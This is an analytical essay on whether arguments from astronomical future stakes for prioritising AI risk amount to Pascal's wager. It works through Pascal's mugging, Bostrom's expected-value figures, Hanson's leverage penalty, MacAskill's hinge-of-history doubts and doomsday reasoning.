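# Is reasoning from astronomical stakes about AI a form of Pascal's wager?

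## The argument from a vast future and the charge against it

In moral philosophy, the argument from astronomical stakes holds that humanity's survival should be a top priority because the future could hold vastly more lives than have existed so far. Estimates run from 10^16 lives, if nobody ever leaves Earth, to 10^52. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, would forfeit them. People who accept the argument conclude that even slightly reducing the probability of such a catastrophe does more good than almost any ordinary charity. Many of them apply this to artificial intelligence because they think that smarter-than-human AI (AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) could cause one. Critics compare this reasoning to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument that even a doubter should bet on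 God because the prize is infinite.

### Expected value and the wager

The argument and Pascal's wager both use expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs one dollar to enter and pays three dollars if a fair coin lands heads. A player is equally likely to end up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected value of playing is (1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1), or fifty cents. Not playing is worth zero, so someone who maximises expected value plays.

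The same calculation applies to lives. A one-in-a-hundred chance of rescuing 1,000 people has the same expected value as rescuing ten people for certain, and plenty of people would accept that trade. By the same rule, a one-in-a-billion chance of rescuing ten billion people is worth just as much, but many people start to hesitate at that trade.

Pascal pushed the prize all the way to infinity. Reason cannot settle whether God exists, he wrote in the notes that became his *Pensées*, yet everyone has to live one way or the other, so the sensible course is to look at the stakes. In the standard modern reconstruction the choice looks like this, where f1, f2 and f3 stand for any finite values:

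| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f1 |
| Wager against God | f2 | f3 |

Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f1 be the finite payoff of wagering for God if God does not exist. Wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × p + f1 × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero. Wagering against God has a finite expected value. So one should wager for God whether p is one half or one in a trillion.

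That last feature weakens the most natural objection, that the probability of Pascal's God is negligible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that an objector has to say that p is exactly zero, or infinitesimal (smaller than every positive real number), or that no probability is appropriate here at all. Strict atheists do say p is zero, but the wager still applies to anyone who assigns it a positive real value, however small.

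The other classic objection, which is more damaging, is that Pascal's table includes only one God when there are many candidates, some of whom would punish the worship of their rivals. Denis Diderot made the point in the eighteenth century: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." One can even imagine a god who admits only atheists to heaven. Each of these gods offers an infinite reward, and the wager gives no way to choose among them. Some of Pascal's defenders answer that when the expected values are all infinite, one should choose the most probable god, but then the choice depends on the evidence for each god, whereas Pascal wanted the stakes to settle it.

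Philosophers have also pointed out that if the prize is infinite, someone who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads has the same expected value as the believer, because half of infinity is still infinity. So does someone who goes out for a hamburger and has a slight chance of converting later. With a finite prize, tossing the coin halves the expected value, rival prizes no longer tie automatically, and a low enough probability makes the bet not worth taking. These differences do not by themselves show that a finite wager is harmless.

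### The mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and essayist, showed otherwise in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Knuth's notation for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the 27th power, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. 3↑↑↑↑3 is still finite, but it is larger again by more than ordinary notation can express.

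Yudkowsky's problem arises from a common way to formalise Occam's razor, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability based on the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Each extra bit halves the probability, but a very short program can specify 3↑↑↑↑3, so a threat can grow in size much faster than it shrinks in probability. Multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by a decimal with as many zeros after the point as the Bible has characters, followed by a 1, still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3. The rival gods cancelled each other, but one cannot count on an opposite threat to cancel this one, because finite quantities cancel only if they match exactly. Any tiny imbalance would determine the decision. A person would laugh the stranger off, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that calculated in this way and had no such instinct. He wrote that he would sooner doubt his own grasp of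 rationality than hand over the five dollars, and that he had no satisfactory solution.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue with simple numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and offers to bring back double the contents the next day, then ten times the contents. Pascal declines. When he concedes a 1 in 1,000 chance that the man would keep such a promise, the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal answers that the man is much less likely to return with 20,000 livres than with 100. The deal remains bad because his probability falls as the promise grows.

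The mugger then tries another order of business. He claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can produce any finite amount of happiness. Before he names an amount, he asks how likely Pascal thinks it that he has these powers and would use them to keep any promise he might make, however extravagant. One in 10 quadrillion, says Pascal, which is 10^-16. Now the mugger makes his offer. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and in return he will supply 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10^18. Multiplied by 10^-16, that comes to 100 expected days for the price of one. Pascal, who has already agreed that each extra happy day is worth as much as the last and that he has no aversion to risk, can see no flaw in the mathematics. He tries to retreat into doubts about infinity, and the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". Pascal hands over the wallet. (In a sequel,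 Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, has a friend advise him to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.)

Almost everyone who reads the dialogue thinks that Pascal makes a mistake. Because the dialogue involves only finite quantities, the mistake must be in the probability he stated, the value he put on all those days, or the rule of multiplying the two.

### Bostrom's calculation

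Four years later, Bostrom himself applied the same rule in earnest in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). For simplicity, he assumes that a life usually has positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value does not depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. He then uses two estimates of how many future lives an existential catastrophe would prevent. Earth alone could support 10^16 lives if it stays habitable for a billion years. If people settle other stars and most future minds are digital minds, which run on computing hardware and may be conscious, the figure is 10^52 lives of a hundred years each.

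How much is it worth to reduce the risk by a very small amount? For Earth alone Bostrom considers a reduction of one millionth of one percentage point. That is 10^-6 × 10^-2, or 10^-8, and

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

A hundred million lives agrees with his own statement of the result, a hundred times the value of a million lives.

For the larger future he is more cautious about the estimate and gives it only a 1 per cent chance of being correct. He also considers a much smaller reduction in risk, one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, which is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. The sum is

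10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30 lives.

Bostrom puts the value at "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. This understates his own figure by a factor of ten billion.

The slip does not weaken Bostrom's conclusion, since the corrected number favours it more strongly, and the calculation for Earth alone is right. It does matter to anyone who wants to calculate how small a reduction in risk would still be worth as much as saving a billion people. The printed figure gives 10^-31, while the correct one gives 10^-41. It is also uncomfortable that such a large error makes so little difference to the conclusion. Another slip of the same size in the same direction would leave 10^10 lives, still ten times the billion that Bostrom sets against them. A conclusion that survives errors this large depends almost entirely on the exponent 52.

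The passage looks even worse when compared with the dialogue. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10^16, and the reduction in risk that Bostrom multiplies by 10^52 is ten thousand times smaller than that. The mugger's offer was also smaller, since his 10^18 happy days amount to about 27 trillion lives of a hundred years, well short of the 10^16 lives that Bostrom allows for Earth alone.

Pascal's 10^-16 was his honest estimate of the mugger's credibility, however, whereas Bostrom chose 10^-20 to show that his conclusion would hold even if a safety programme achieved far less than anyone expects. In the same paper, he reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk of existential catastrophe this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he grants that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment. If those estimates are anywhere near right, the catastrophe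 is not a remote possibility, but whether anyone can reduce its probability by much more than 10^-20 is a separate question.

### Three complaints under one name

The charge caught on in August 2015, when *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) appeared in Vox. In it, the journalist Dylan Matthews reported from a conference of effective altruists on Google's campus in Mountain View. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Several of them told Matthews that global poverty was a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. When he doubted that anyone could do much about that danger, they usually answered that even a minute chance of success would outweigh poverty relief, given 10^52 possible future people. Matthews called this Pascal's mugging. Others have since used that name, or "Pascal's wager", for objections that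 differ considerably from one another.

One complaint is that the probability is tiny. A contributor to Edge's 2015 essay collection *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* called worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid". According to this contributor, people who worry concede that the machines are very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but say the stakes are high enough to justify devoting some brainpower to the problem. The contributor regards this as Pascal's mugging again and would rather see attention go to more probable dangers. The objection applies only to people who make that concession, and someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in ten does not make it. Defenders usually reply that a large payoff is no evidence of a small probability. *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, similarly argues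 that if AI safety work has decent prospects, its supporters do not need to rely on Pascal's mugging.

Matthews also objected that the probabilities in these arguments are "literally just made up". The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the passage, in abridged form, in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). Giving $1,000 to an AI safety institute might lower the risk of extinction by 10^-17, in which case the gift saves 10^35 lives in expectation and is the best donation in history. Or the true figure might have more than sixty zeros after the decimal point, in which case the gift saves a minute fraction of one life in expectation. Matthews did not believe that anyone knows enough to tell which figure is right.

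Alexander answers that made-up numbers still have to be believable. He puts the smaller figure at 10^-66 and describes an event of about that probability. In one particular second, on the day after a tied presidential election, a tornado picks up an AI researcher holding his second winning lottery ticket in a row, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. Alexander says nobody who thinks it through believes that a donation to AI safety is less likely to help than this event is to happen. This rules out 10^-66 as a serious guess at the chance that a donation averts a catastrophe. But the calculation needs the donation's net effect, and the argument does less to settle that. Some donations might do harm, for example by hastening the technology, and if the good and bad possibilities nearly balance, the difference between them can be arbitrarily small even if neither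 is extremely unlikely. Ruling out 10^-66 also leaves an enormous range of believable numbers.

Bostrom had granted part of Matthews's point two years earlier. He wrote that much of the risk over the next century may lie in speculative scenarios whose probability cannot be estimated precisely by any rigorous method, but he denied that this makes the risk negligible. In his example, a cave is unsafe for someone deciding whether to enter as long as they cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives in it.

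The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow made a new version of the complaint about evidence in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (April 2026), published on his site Pluralistic. He had just shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. By Doctorow's account, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. Doctorow called this "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager" and asked, "how do you know when you've lost?" He argued that if $1.4 trillion of spending has not produced a machine god, believers can always say that the next few trillion will.

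It is a fair question to put to anyone whose probability never changes, whatever happens. But the money in Doctorow's example belongs to the people trying to build superhuman AI, and Bengio wants protection from such AI. Doctorow's case also does not involve future populations. He begins by saying he does not think current techniques will lead to intelligence, so his real disagreement with Bengio is about whether superhuman AI can be built.

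The last complaint is that the size of the payoff alone decides the conclusion. Matthews made it with a story, which the blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints. A wizard announces that humanity will go extinct unless someone pays him $10 for a spell. Even if the chance that he is right is so small that it takes more than fifteen zeros to write down, multiplying it by 10^52 lives gives an expected benefit of more than 10^30 lives. Matthews wrote that one could defend "just about anything" like this. His point was the same as Diderot's about the imam, that if the stakes settle the matter whatever the probability, they do so equally well for any cause that someone claims will prevent extinction. Bostrom invites the complaint when he says that perhaps the strongest reason to judge existential risk significant is "the extreme magnitude of the values at stake". He presumably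 means significant for practical purposes, since he goes on to say that even a small probability could matter a great deal, but a careless reader could take him to mean that the stakes are evidence for the danger.

Writers outside philosophy sometimes make the comparison with Pascal's wager more loosely. A review in The New Republic of Robert Wright's book *The God Test* opens with Diderot's joke and criticizes AI's prophets of both doom and abundance for lacking intellectual humility. This criticism is about credulity, so a calculation of expected value would not answer it.

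An argument can be open to one of these complaints without the other, as an example from Alexander shows. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant asteroid striking Earth fairly precisely, so the number isn't made up. But it is small, and if 10^52 lives depend on it, the payoff will swamp every other consideration, just as it does with the wizard. AI may present the reverse combination, a probability of several per cent or more based on much weaker evidence. "Pascalian" can describe reasoning whose conclusion depends on a tiny probability multiplied by a huge payoff, or reasoning that depends on an unsupported probability. Answering the first complaint means showing that the probability is larger than the critic thinks or that tiny probabilities deserve their full weight, while answering the second means giving evidence for the probability.

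### The argument as a product

Written out, the argument multiplies three quantities:

expected lives gained = size of the future × probability that it is attainable and lasts × difference-making probability

The difference-making probability is the amount by which a given action changes the probability of catastrophe. Bostrom's two calculations fit the formula as follows.

| | Earth alone | Other stars and digital minds |
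|---|---|---|
| Size of the future, in lives | 10^16 | 10^52 |
| Probability that it is attainable and lasts | 1 (no discount applied) | 10^-2 |
| Difference-making probability | 10^-8 | 10^-20 |
| Expected lives gained | 10^8 | 10^30 |

The middle quantity, 1 per cent in the table, has to cover every condition that a future of 10^52 lives requires. People or their machines must be able to reach other stars, digital minds must be possible, their lives must count morally, and no later catastrophe can end that future soon after this one has been avoided.

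No action can remove more risk than exists, so an action's difference-making probability cannot exceed the baseline risk, which is the probability that the catastrophe happens if nobody takes the action. If the baseline risk from AI is 10 per cent, the difference-making probability of any safety measure is at most 0.1, and that of a single donation is far smaller. A person can therefore think an AI catastrophe quite likely and still have only a tiny probability of preventing it through their own choice. The 10^-20 in Bostrom's larger calculation is a difference-making probability.

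Because every quantity is finite, a low enough value for any one of them could in principle defeat the argument, which was never true of Pascal's p. In practice the exponents make this hard. Someone who thinks the settlement of the stars is ten billion times less likely than Bostrom allowed, and lowers the middle figure from 10^-2 to 10^-12, still has 10^20 expected lives. The rule that one should do whatever has the highest expected value is separate from the product, so a person could accept every number in the table and still refuse to follow it.

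## What goes wrong in Pascal's mugging, and whether it goes wrong here

Defenders who say that a large payoff is no evidence of a small probability are usually following Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* (2009). He had remarked that if physics turns out to let a civilisation last for ever, missing that future would outweigh every finite mistake, and someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. Yudkowsky argues that the wager fails for two reasons unrelated to the size of the prize. The Christian God is such a complicated hypothesis that its probability is tiny, and rival gods with similarly tiny probabilities offer the opposite payoff for the same act.

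He complains that people who bring up Pascal as soon as they hear of a large payoff check for neither fault. His example of their reasoning is about cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them:

1. Cryonics has a large payoff.
2. Therefore the argument for it works even if the probability is tiny.
3. Therefore the probability is tiny.
4. Therefore it isn't worth thinking about.

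The third line does not follow from the second. An argument that would survive a tiny probability may have a large one.

Yudkowsky's examples were cryonics and infinite physics, and the reply applies only partly to AI and space. He argued that cryonics follows from what neuroscientists believe about how brains store memories, if technology keeps advancing, and that many simple laws of physics would allow unlimited computation. He wrote that both possibilities get "significant chunks of probability mass purely on merit". Someone who thinks that smarter-than-human AI and the settlement of space are ordinary predictions of accepted science can say the same of them. If the science holds up, line 3 is as unfounded for AI and space as it is for cryonics.

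But a person who signs up for cryonics is buying their own revival, so the chance that it works is roughly the chance that their money makes a difference. A donor to AI safety can't assume this, because even if AI and space settlement were certain, the donation might not affect how they turn out. It is also harder to dismiss the possibility of a large harm that offsets the hoped-for benefit. Yudkowsky calls the bad outcome of cryonics, waking in a dystopia where you aren't allowed to die, too exotic to balance the good ones, but AI safety work could hasten dangerous AI without anything exotic happening. So his reply works against critics who infer a small probability from a large payoff, but not against those who have examined the probabilities and found them small.

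### Payoffs that outrun their improbability

Neither fault Yudkowsky found in the wager is enough to explain what goes wrong in the mugging. The probability that the mugger is telling the truth is tiny, but not tiny enough to offset the size of the payoff, and opposite finite payoffs do not cancel exactly. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky explains that he had meant the mugging as a conflict between two standard theories, one about what to believe and the other about what to do.

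The theory of belief is the complexity prior, the version of Occam's razor behind the original mugging. It halves a hypothesis's probability for each bit needed to describe it, so a 20-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,048,576. Raising that to even odds takes evidence about a million times more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Evidence that strong can be easy to get. For example, anyone who tosses a coin 20 times and writes down the results comes to believe in a sequence that had about a one in a million chance of occurring.

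A hypothesis that takes 332 bits to describe has a prior probability of about 10^-100. If the mugger offers to save 10^100 lives, one can answer that his full story, including the laws of his home universe and the state of mind that led him to make the offer, would take well over 332 bits. Its probability would then be far enough below 10^-100 to make the expected value small.

Now let him offer 10^(10^100) lives, a number called a googolplex. Suppose his story takes 1,000 bits, which gives it a probability of about 10^-301. The expected number of lives saved is

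10^(10^100) × 10^-301 = 10^(10^100 − 301).

Subtracting 301 from 10^100 barely changes it. To offset the payoff, the story would have to be about 3 × 10^100 bits long, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. Yet "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 100" is a short phrase, and a short program can compute the number.

The mugger is only one case of this. An expected value is a sum over every hypothesis, and for each hypothesis there is another that takes only a few more bits to state but involves incomparably more lives. The terms therefore keep growing, and the sum never settles on a value. Ordinary prediction avoids this because no hypothesis can give tomorrow's rain a probability above one, so the falling weights keep the total finite, whereas utilities have no upper limit. Someone who weights hypotheses by simplicity and maximizes expected utility cannot say what handing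 over five dollars is worth, or even eating breakfast.

### A universe of ordinary size

According to Yudkowsky, hypotheses about the visible universe, with its 10^80 or so atoms, don't cause this problem, because a payoff has to be something like a googolplex to outweigh a prior probability that halves with every bit of complexity. He regrets coining "Pascal's mugging", because people now use it for the feeling of being mugged by any high-stakes appeal, whether or not the probability is low.

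He is right about convergence. If no action can affect more than 10^80 lives, no expected value can exceed 10^80, because probabilities add up to one. But a sum can converge and still depend almost entirely on a tiny probability. Offsetting a factor of 10^80 takes about 266 bits of added complexity, roughly the information in 33 characters of plain text, and the complexity prior does not guarantee that every foolish claim about the fate of the galaxies is that much more complex than its sober rivals. Matthews's wizard needed only 10^52 lives. Bostrom's mugger offered 10^18 happy days, and Yudkowsky says he would put the chance of a random person having such powers below 1 in 10^18. That may well be sensible, but it is a judgment about one probability and does not depend on convergence.

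*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, draws a more useful line for practical purposes. People routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks or act to prevent them, and the post argues that risks at least that probable should not be called muggings. Its example of a troubling trade is a 10^-20 chance of 10^40, which few people would treat as equivalent to a certain 10^20, although the expected value is the same. Both payoffs fit easily inside a universe of 10^80 atoms, so Pascalian reasoning about tiny probabilities can occur in a universe too small for Yudkowsky's formal problem.

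The restriction to the visible universe also needs a defence. Anyone who maximises expected value over everything that might be true has to include hypotheses on which the universe is far larger or physics permits unlimited computation. Yudkowsky himself insisted in 2009 that unlimited computation was a real possibility. If it has one chance in a thousand of being true, it adds an infinite or undefined quantity that swamps the 10^80. People who argue from astronomical stakes generally leave out such possibilities and assume a finite future. This is reasonable enough, but it departs from the rule they say they are following, and critics can fairly ask why they draw the line just beyond the future they care about. Rules that ignore small probabilities do not justify that line by themselves, since one in a thousand is not small.

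### Hanson's leverage penalty

If the trouble is that payoffs grow faster than probabilities shrink, an obvious repair is to make the probabilities shrink as fast as the payoffs grow. The economist Robin Hanson suggested this in a comment on Yudkowsky's 2007 post. Yudkowsky calls it a leverage penalty. It lowers the prior probability that you can affect N people by a factor proportional to N.

Applied bluntly, the penalty leads to absurdity. The title character of *Pascal's Muggle* applies it that way (a Muggle, in the Harry Potter novels, is someone without magic). A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives, and the Muggle puts the chance that he can and will at one in a googolplex. The mugger then tears open the sky and shows himself at the keyboard from which he runs the world. The Muggle still refuses, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex takes more than 10^100 bits of evidence,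 which is more than a human brain can take in. A few days later, a colleague at the Muggle's physics institute finds simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the data. The Muggle rejects those too, because they imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex people, which would give people alive today influence on a scale he refuses to believe in.

Hanson's reason for the penalty makes it less arbitrary. However many people exist, very few of them can determine the fate of all the rest. Suppose that up to ten people can count as "solely responsible" for an event if it results from a chain of their decisions, and that at most ten such events can settle any one person's fate. Then someone picked at random from everyone who exists has at most a 100/N chance of being solely responsible for the fate of N people. Being in that position is improbable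 when N is large, but evidence can show that someone is in it.

Yudkowsky applies this to humanity. He assumes that the matter within reach could support about 10^80 centuries of life, a number he openly borrows from the count of atoms for convenience. About 10^11 humans have ever lived, for no more than a century or so each. If they share responsibility for that future, and each unit of it has at most ten such turning points, the prior probability of being one of them is

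10^11 × 10 ÷ 10^80 = 10^-68,

which corresponds to about 226 bits. The same formula gives the following priors for other sizes of future:

| Size of the future | Prior probability of being one of the 10^11 | Evidence needed to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 (Bostrom, Earth alone) | 10^-4 | 13 bits |
| 10^52 (Bostrom, other stars and digital minds) | 10^-40 | 133 bits |
| 10^80 (Yudkowsky) | 10^-68 | 226 bits |
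| 10^(10^100) (the mugger) | about one in a googolplex | about 3 × 10^100 bits |

The eyes send the brain roughly a megabit per second, so they can easily supply 226 bits. For those bits to be the right kind of evidence, the experience of looking round a room on Earth, with a human body and human memories, has to be about 10^68 times more likely for an early human than for a randomly chosen inhabitant of the whole future. Taken at face value, it is, because almost everyone in a future of 10^80 life-centuries lives elsewhere, much later and without an organic body. Yudkowsky adds that if 10,000 people make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies, someone who already knows they are an early human has a 1 in 10 million chance of being one of them, which requires only 23 more bits. Being born on Earth is therefore far more surprising than going on to matter that much.

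The calculation establishes less than it may appear to, because it uses no evidence about AI. The 226 bits show that you live on Earth near the beginning of its history. Looking round the room doesn't support the further claims that a catastrophe threatens in your lifetime and that a particular donation makes it less likely. The penalty does stop the stakes from settling the matter. Before any evidence comes in, multiplying N lives by a probability proportional to 1/N gives the same answer however large N is, so a wizard gains nothing by claiming that more lives are at stake.

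### Where Yudkowsky ends up

Evidence cannot offset the penalty for extremely large numbers. In a world of 3↑↑↑3 people, a great many will hallucinate by chance that they control the fate of the others, and they will far outnumber those who actually do. Your experiences therefore cannot show that you are one of the exceptions. Yudkowsky generously caps the strength of the evidence a person could take in over a century at 10^(10^26) to 1, which is negligible compared with 3↑↑↑3.

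Yudkowsky noticed late on that the penalty still lets you respond to the torn sky. Suppose that such a sight is a billion times likelier if the mugger is telling the truth. The probability then rises from 1/3↑↑↑3 to 10^9/3↑↑↑3, and multiplying by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected billion lives for five dollars. You hand over the money while remaining practically certain that the mugger is lying. Even if he had promised to save far more lives, the expected number would still be a billion, because it now depends only on the strength of the evidence. Yudkowsky finds this better than the Muggle's stubbornness but "a bit suspicious", and it makes him nervous that someone would pay while claiming to believe that the payment almost certainly does nothing.

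He says he himself would refuse the mugger in the ordinary alley, pay if the sky really opened, and then reconsider how he had arrived at so small a prior. He argues that someone with well-calibrated beliefs should almost never meet strong evidence for a particular claim to which they had assigned a probability of 10^-100. If they do, the 10^-100 was probably a mistake.

The mugger can fairly reply that if Yudkowsky already knows a torn sky would convince him, and a torn sky is evidence of only limited strength, then he cannot really think the offer as improbable as 1 in 3↑↑↑3. His own plans imply a probability high enough that, once multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, it obliges him to pay now. Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency but argues that reasoners with limited computing power have to revise their starting probabilities in this way. For example, a mathematician who accepts some axioms may give a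 theorem a 50 per cent chance and raise it to 90 per cent on seeing a proof sketch, even though the axioms implied the theorem all along. But he insists that somebody must actually produce the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it.

Yudkowsky's final proposal combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. Under the leverage penalty alone, an offer to save N lives has probability 1/N, so every offer is worth one expected life, and an endless list of offers adds up to infinity. Also halving the probability for each bit of complexity makes the total finite. Yudkowsky can think of only one kind of reality that would match such a prior: a collection of all possible universes in which simpler ones are somehow more real, and each universe divides its share of reality among everything in it. He calls what is divided "magical reality fluid" so as not to mistake the phrase for an explanation.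 He has no better candidate, but he describes the proposal as recent and weak, and worries that it may imply something crazy about how people should reason from the fact of their own existence. He first labelled the problem semi-open and later changed that to "wide-open".

The best-known reply to the charge of Pascal's mugging comes from someone who does not think he has solved the problem. This matters less for a future of 10^52 or 10^80 lives, because the parts of his proposal he trusts least are meant for numbers like 3↑↑↑3. The part that bears on AI is the step where he takes the evidence that he is an early human at face value.

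### Doubts about living at a special time

The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, thinks people should be slower to take such claims at face value. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), he considers the claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live, in a civilisation that one day spreads to the stars. He measures a person's influence by how much expected good they can do by spending a unit of resources directly rather than investing it.

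MacAskill starts from the self-sampling assumption, under which you set your prior as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever exists. If people settle a thousandth of the Milky Way's stars as densely as a thinly populated Earth, about 10^24 people are still to come. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people is then 10^6 ÷ 10^24, or 10^-18, which MacAskill compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. Even with only 10^14 people to come, it would be one in a hundred million.

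Up to this point the argument resembles Hanson's, and MacAskill agrees that evidence can overcome a minute prior. Someone who deals out a shuffled pack of cards rightly believes in an order that had a probability of 1 in 10^68, which is also Yudkowsky's figure for early humans. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the sensible conclusion is that nobody shuffled the pack, even though a shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other. MacAskill says that the belief that one lives at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because bad reasoning could readily explain it. Present events are more vivid than future ones, and people who want the world to take extinction seriously have a motive to find the risk high. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si made a similar claim about his own time when he told his king that their chance to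 unify the country was the one moment in 10,000 ages.

Raising a claim's probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten requires evidence that is about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance supplies a factor of about three, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill cannot see how informal arguments about future technology could provide so much stronger evidence. He also argues from the historical trend that an educated European in 1600 would have done better to pass money on to us than to spend it, because that person believed in werewolves, knew nothing of most threats to humanity and held moral views that most people now reject. Knowledge is still growing, and our successors may be as far ahead of us as we are of that European. MacAskill concludes that altruists should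 mostly invest their money, since at 5 per cent a year a sum grows 17,000-fold in two centuries.

MacAskill therefore does not dispute the astronomical stakes. If he is right, spending now is less likely to make a difference than enthusiasts think, and the money should be saved for later. But saving it makes sense only if civilisation survives to spend it. He treats the risk that it will not survive separately, as a discount on the future, so someone who believes there is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe this century can accept much of his argument and still want to act at once.

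Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill has defined the problem away. Those who call this a decisive century usually mean that humanity might not survive it, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim takes survival and a vast future for granted. If survival is uncertain, the prior changes enormously. Let N be the number of people still to come, in millions, counting those alive now. The self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/N of being in the top million, so when N is unknown one has to average 1/N over its possible values, and that average is nothing like one divided by the average of N. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last, that possibility alone contributes

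0.1 × 1/7,700 ≈ 1.3 × 10^-5,

about thirteen orders of magnitude above MacAskill's 10^-18. The correction is sound mathematics. However, the 10 per cent is an assumption, and it is just what somebody sceptical of AI risk would want to see argued for. Mogensen has shown that a prior cannot rule out a dangerous century in advance, which is some way from showing that this is one.

Others have pointed out that influence is unlikely to fall at random across history. Some events, such as extinction, can't happen again once they have happened, so early people are more likely to be alive when they happen. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a prior that accounts for this. In the simplest such model, Laplace's rule of succession, an event that has not occurred in n periods has a 1/(n + 2) chance of occurring in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is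 about 1 in 2,000. MacAskill rejects Ord's proposal because its results depend heavily on the choice of reference class, and because it would have made it very likely that the most influential people lived in the past. He prefers to treat the reasons for expecting early people to matter as evidence, rather than build them into the prior.

Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety, argues in *Thoughts on whether we're living at the most influential time in history* that once you take into account how early we are, being influential is no longer very surprising. MacAskill's own numbers support this. The chance of being among the first 10^11 of 10^24 people is 10^-13, but if the future is that large, we already know we are early. If the million most influential people all fall within that early group, our chance of being one of them is 10^-5 rather than 10^-18. MacAskill concedes much of this.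 He counts life on a single planet and today's rapid growth as real reasons to expect the most influential people to live within the next few thousand years, but he denies that they point to us in particular rather than to people a few centuries from now. His remaining disagreement with those who think our time is the most influential is over a factor of thousands or so, which good evidence about AI, but not vague unease, could overcome.

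Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, answers the charge of fishiness by claiming that every view of humanity's future is strange. If people settle the galaxy, we live at the very start of an immense history, and even a delay of 100,000 years would hardly change that when the future lasts for billions. If they never do, something permanently stops a technological species soon after it has begun to leave its planet. Economic growth also makes the present look unusual. MacAskill calculates that after 10,000 years of growth at even 2 per cent a year, the economy would produce 10^19 times its present output for every atom in the galaxy, so the present rate cannot be normal. Karnofsky's claim counts against rejecting a galactic future simply because it would make our own time extraordinary. But a strange time need not be one in which a donation matters, and the strangeness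 doesn't answer MacAskill's worry about bias.

### Simulated people and short futures

We could also be wrong that we live on early Earth. A civilisation of 10^52 lives might run simulations of its ancestors, and people inside one would have the same evidence of living on early Earth as the originals. Yudkowsky considers a case with 10^20 simulated copies of each experience and says this would dilute one's leverage, though perhaps leave it large. Dividing the 10^30 lives in Bostrom's calculation by 10^20 leaves 10^10.

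Assuming a fixed number of copies may overstate the stakes, because a larger future could run more of them. Suppose that one in every million future lives is a simulation of an early human. A future of 10^52 lives would then contain 10^46 simulations, compared with 10^11 originals. The chance of being an original would be 10^-35, and the expected stakes would be 10^52 × 10^-35, or 10^17 lives. Starting from 10^80 lives also gives 10^17, so the result doesn't depend on the size of the future, as under the leverage penalty. But someone who is 10 per cent confident that nobody will ever run such simulations still has expected stakes of about a tenth of the original 10^52 lives, unless the experience of being early is itself strong evidence that one is simulated. Yudkowsky mentions that possibility and sets it aside.

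The other unflattering reading is that humanity will end soon, and we are somewhere near the middle of its history rather than at the start. This is the doomsday argument, and it follows from the same self-sampling assumption that MacAskill uses. Suppose that the total number of humans will be either 2 × 10^11 or 10^52, and that the larger future has a probability of 1 per cent, as Bostrom assumes. The chance of finding yourself among the first 10^11 humans is one half in the first case and 10^-41 in the second. Given that we are among them, the probability of the larger future falls to about 2 × 10^-43. Multiplying that by 10^52 gives an expected two billion lives, fewer than the number of people alive today. If this reasoning is correct, the expected stakes are not astronomical, however feasible AI and space travel may be.

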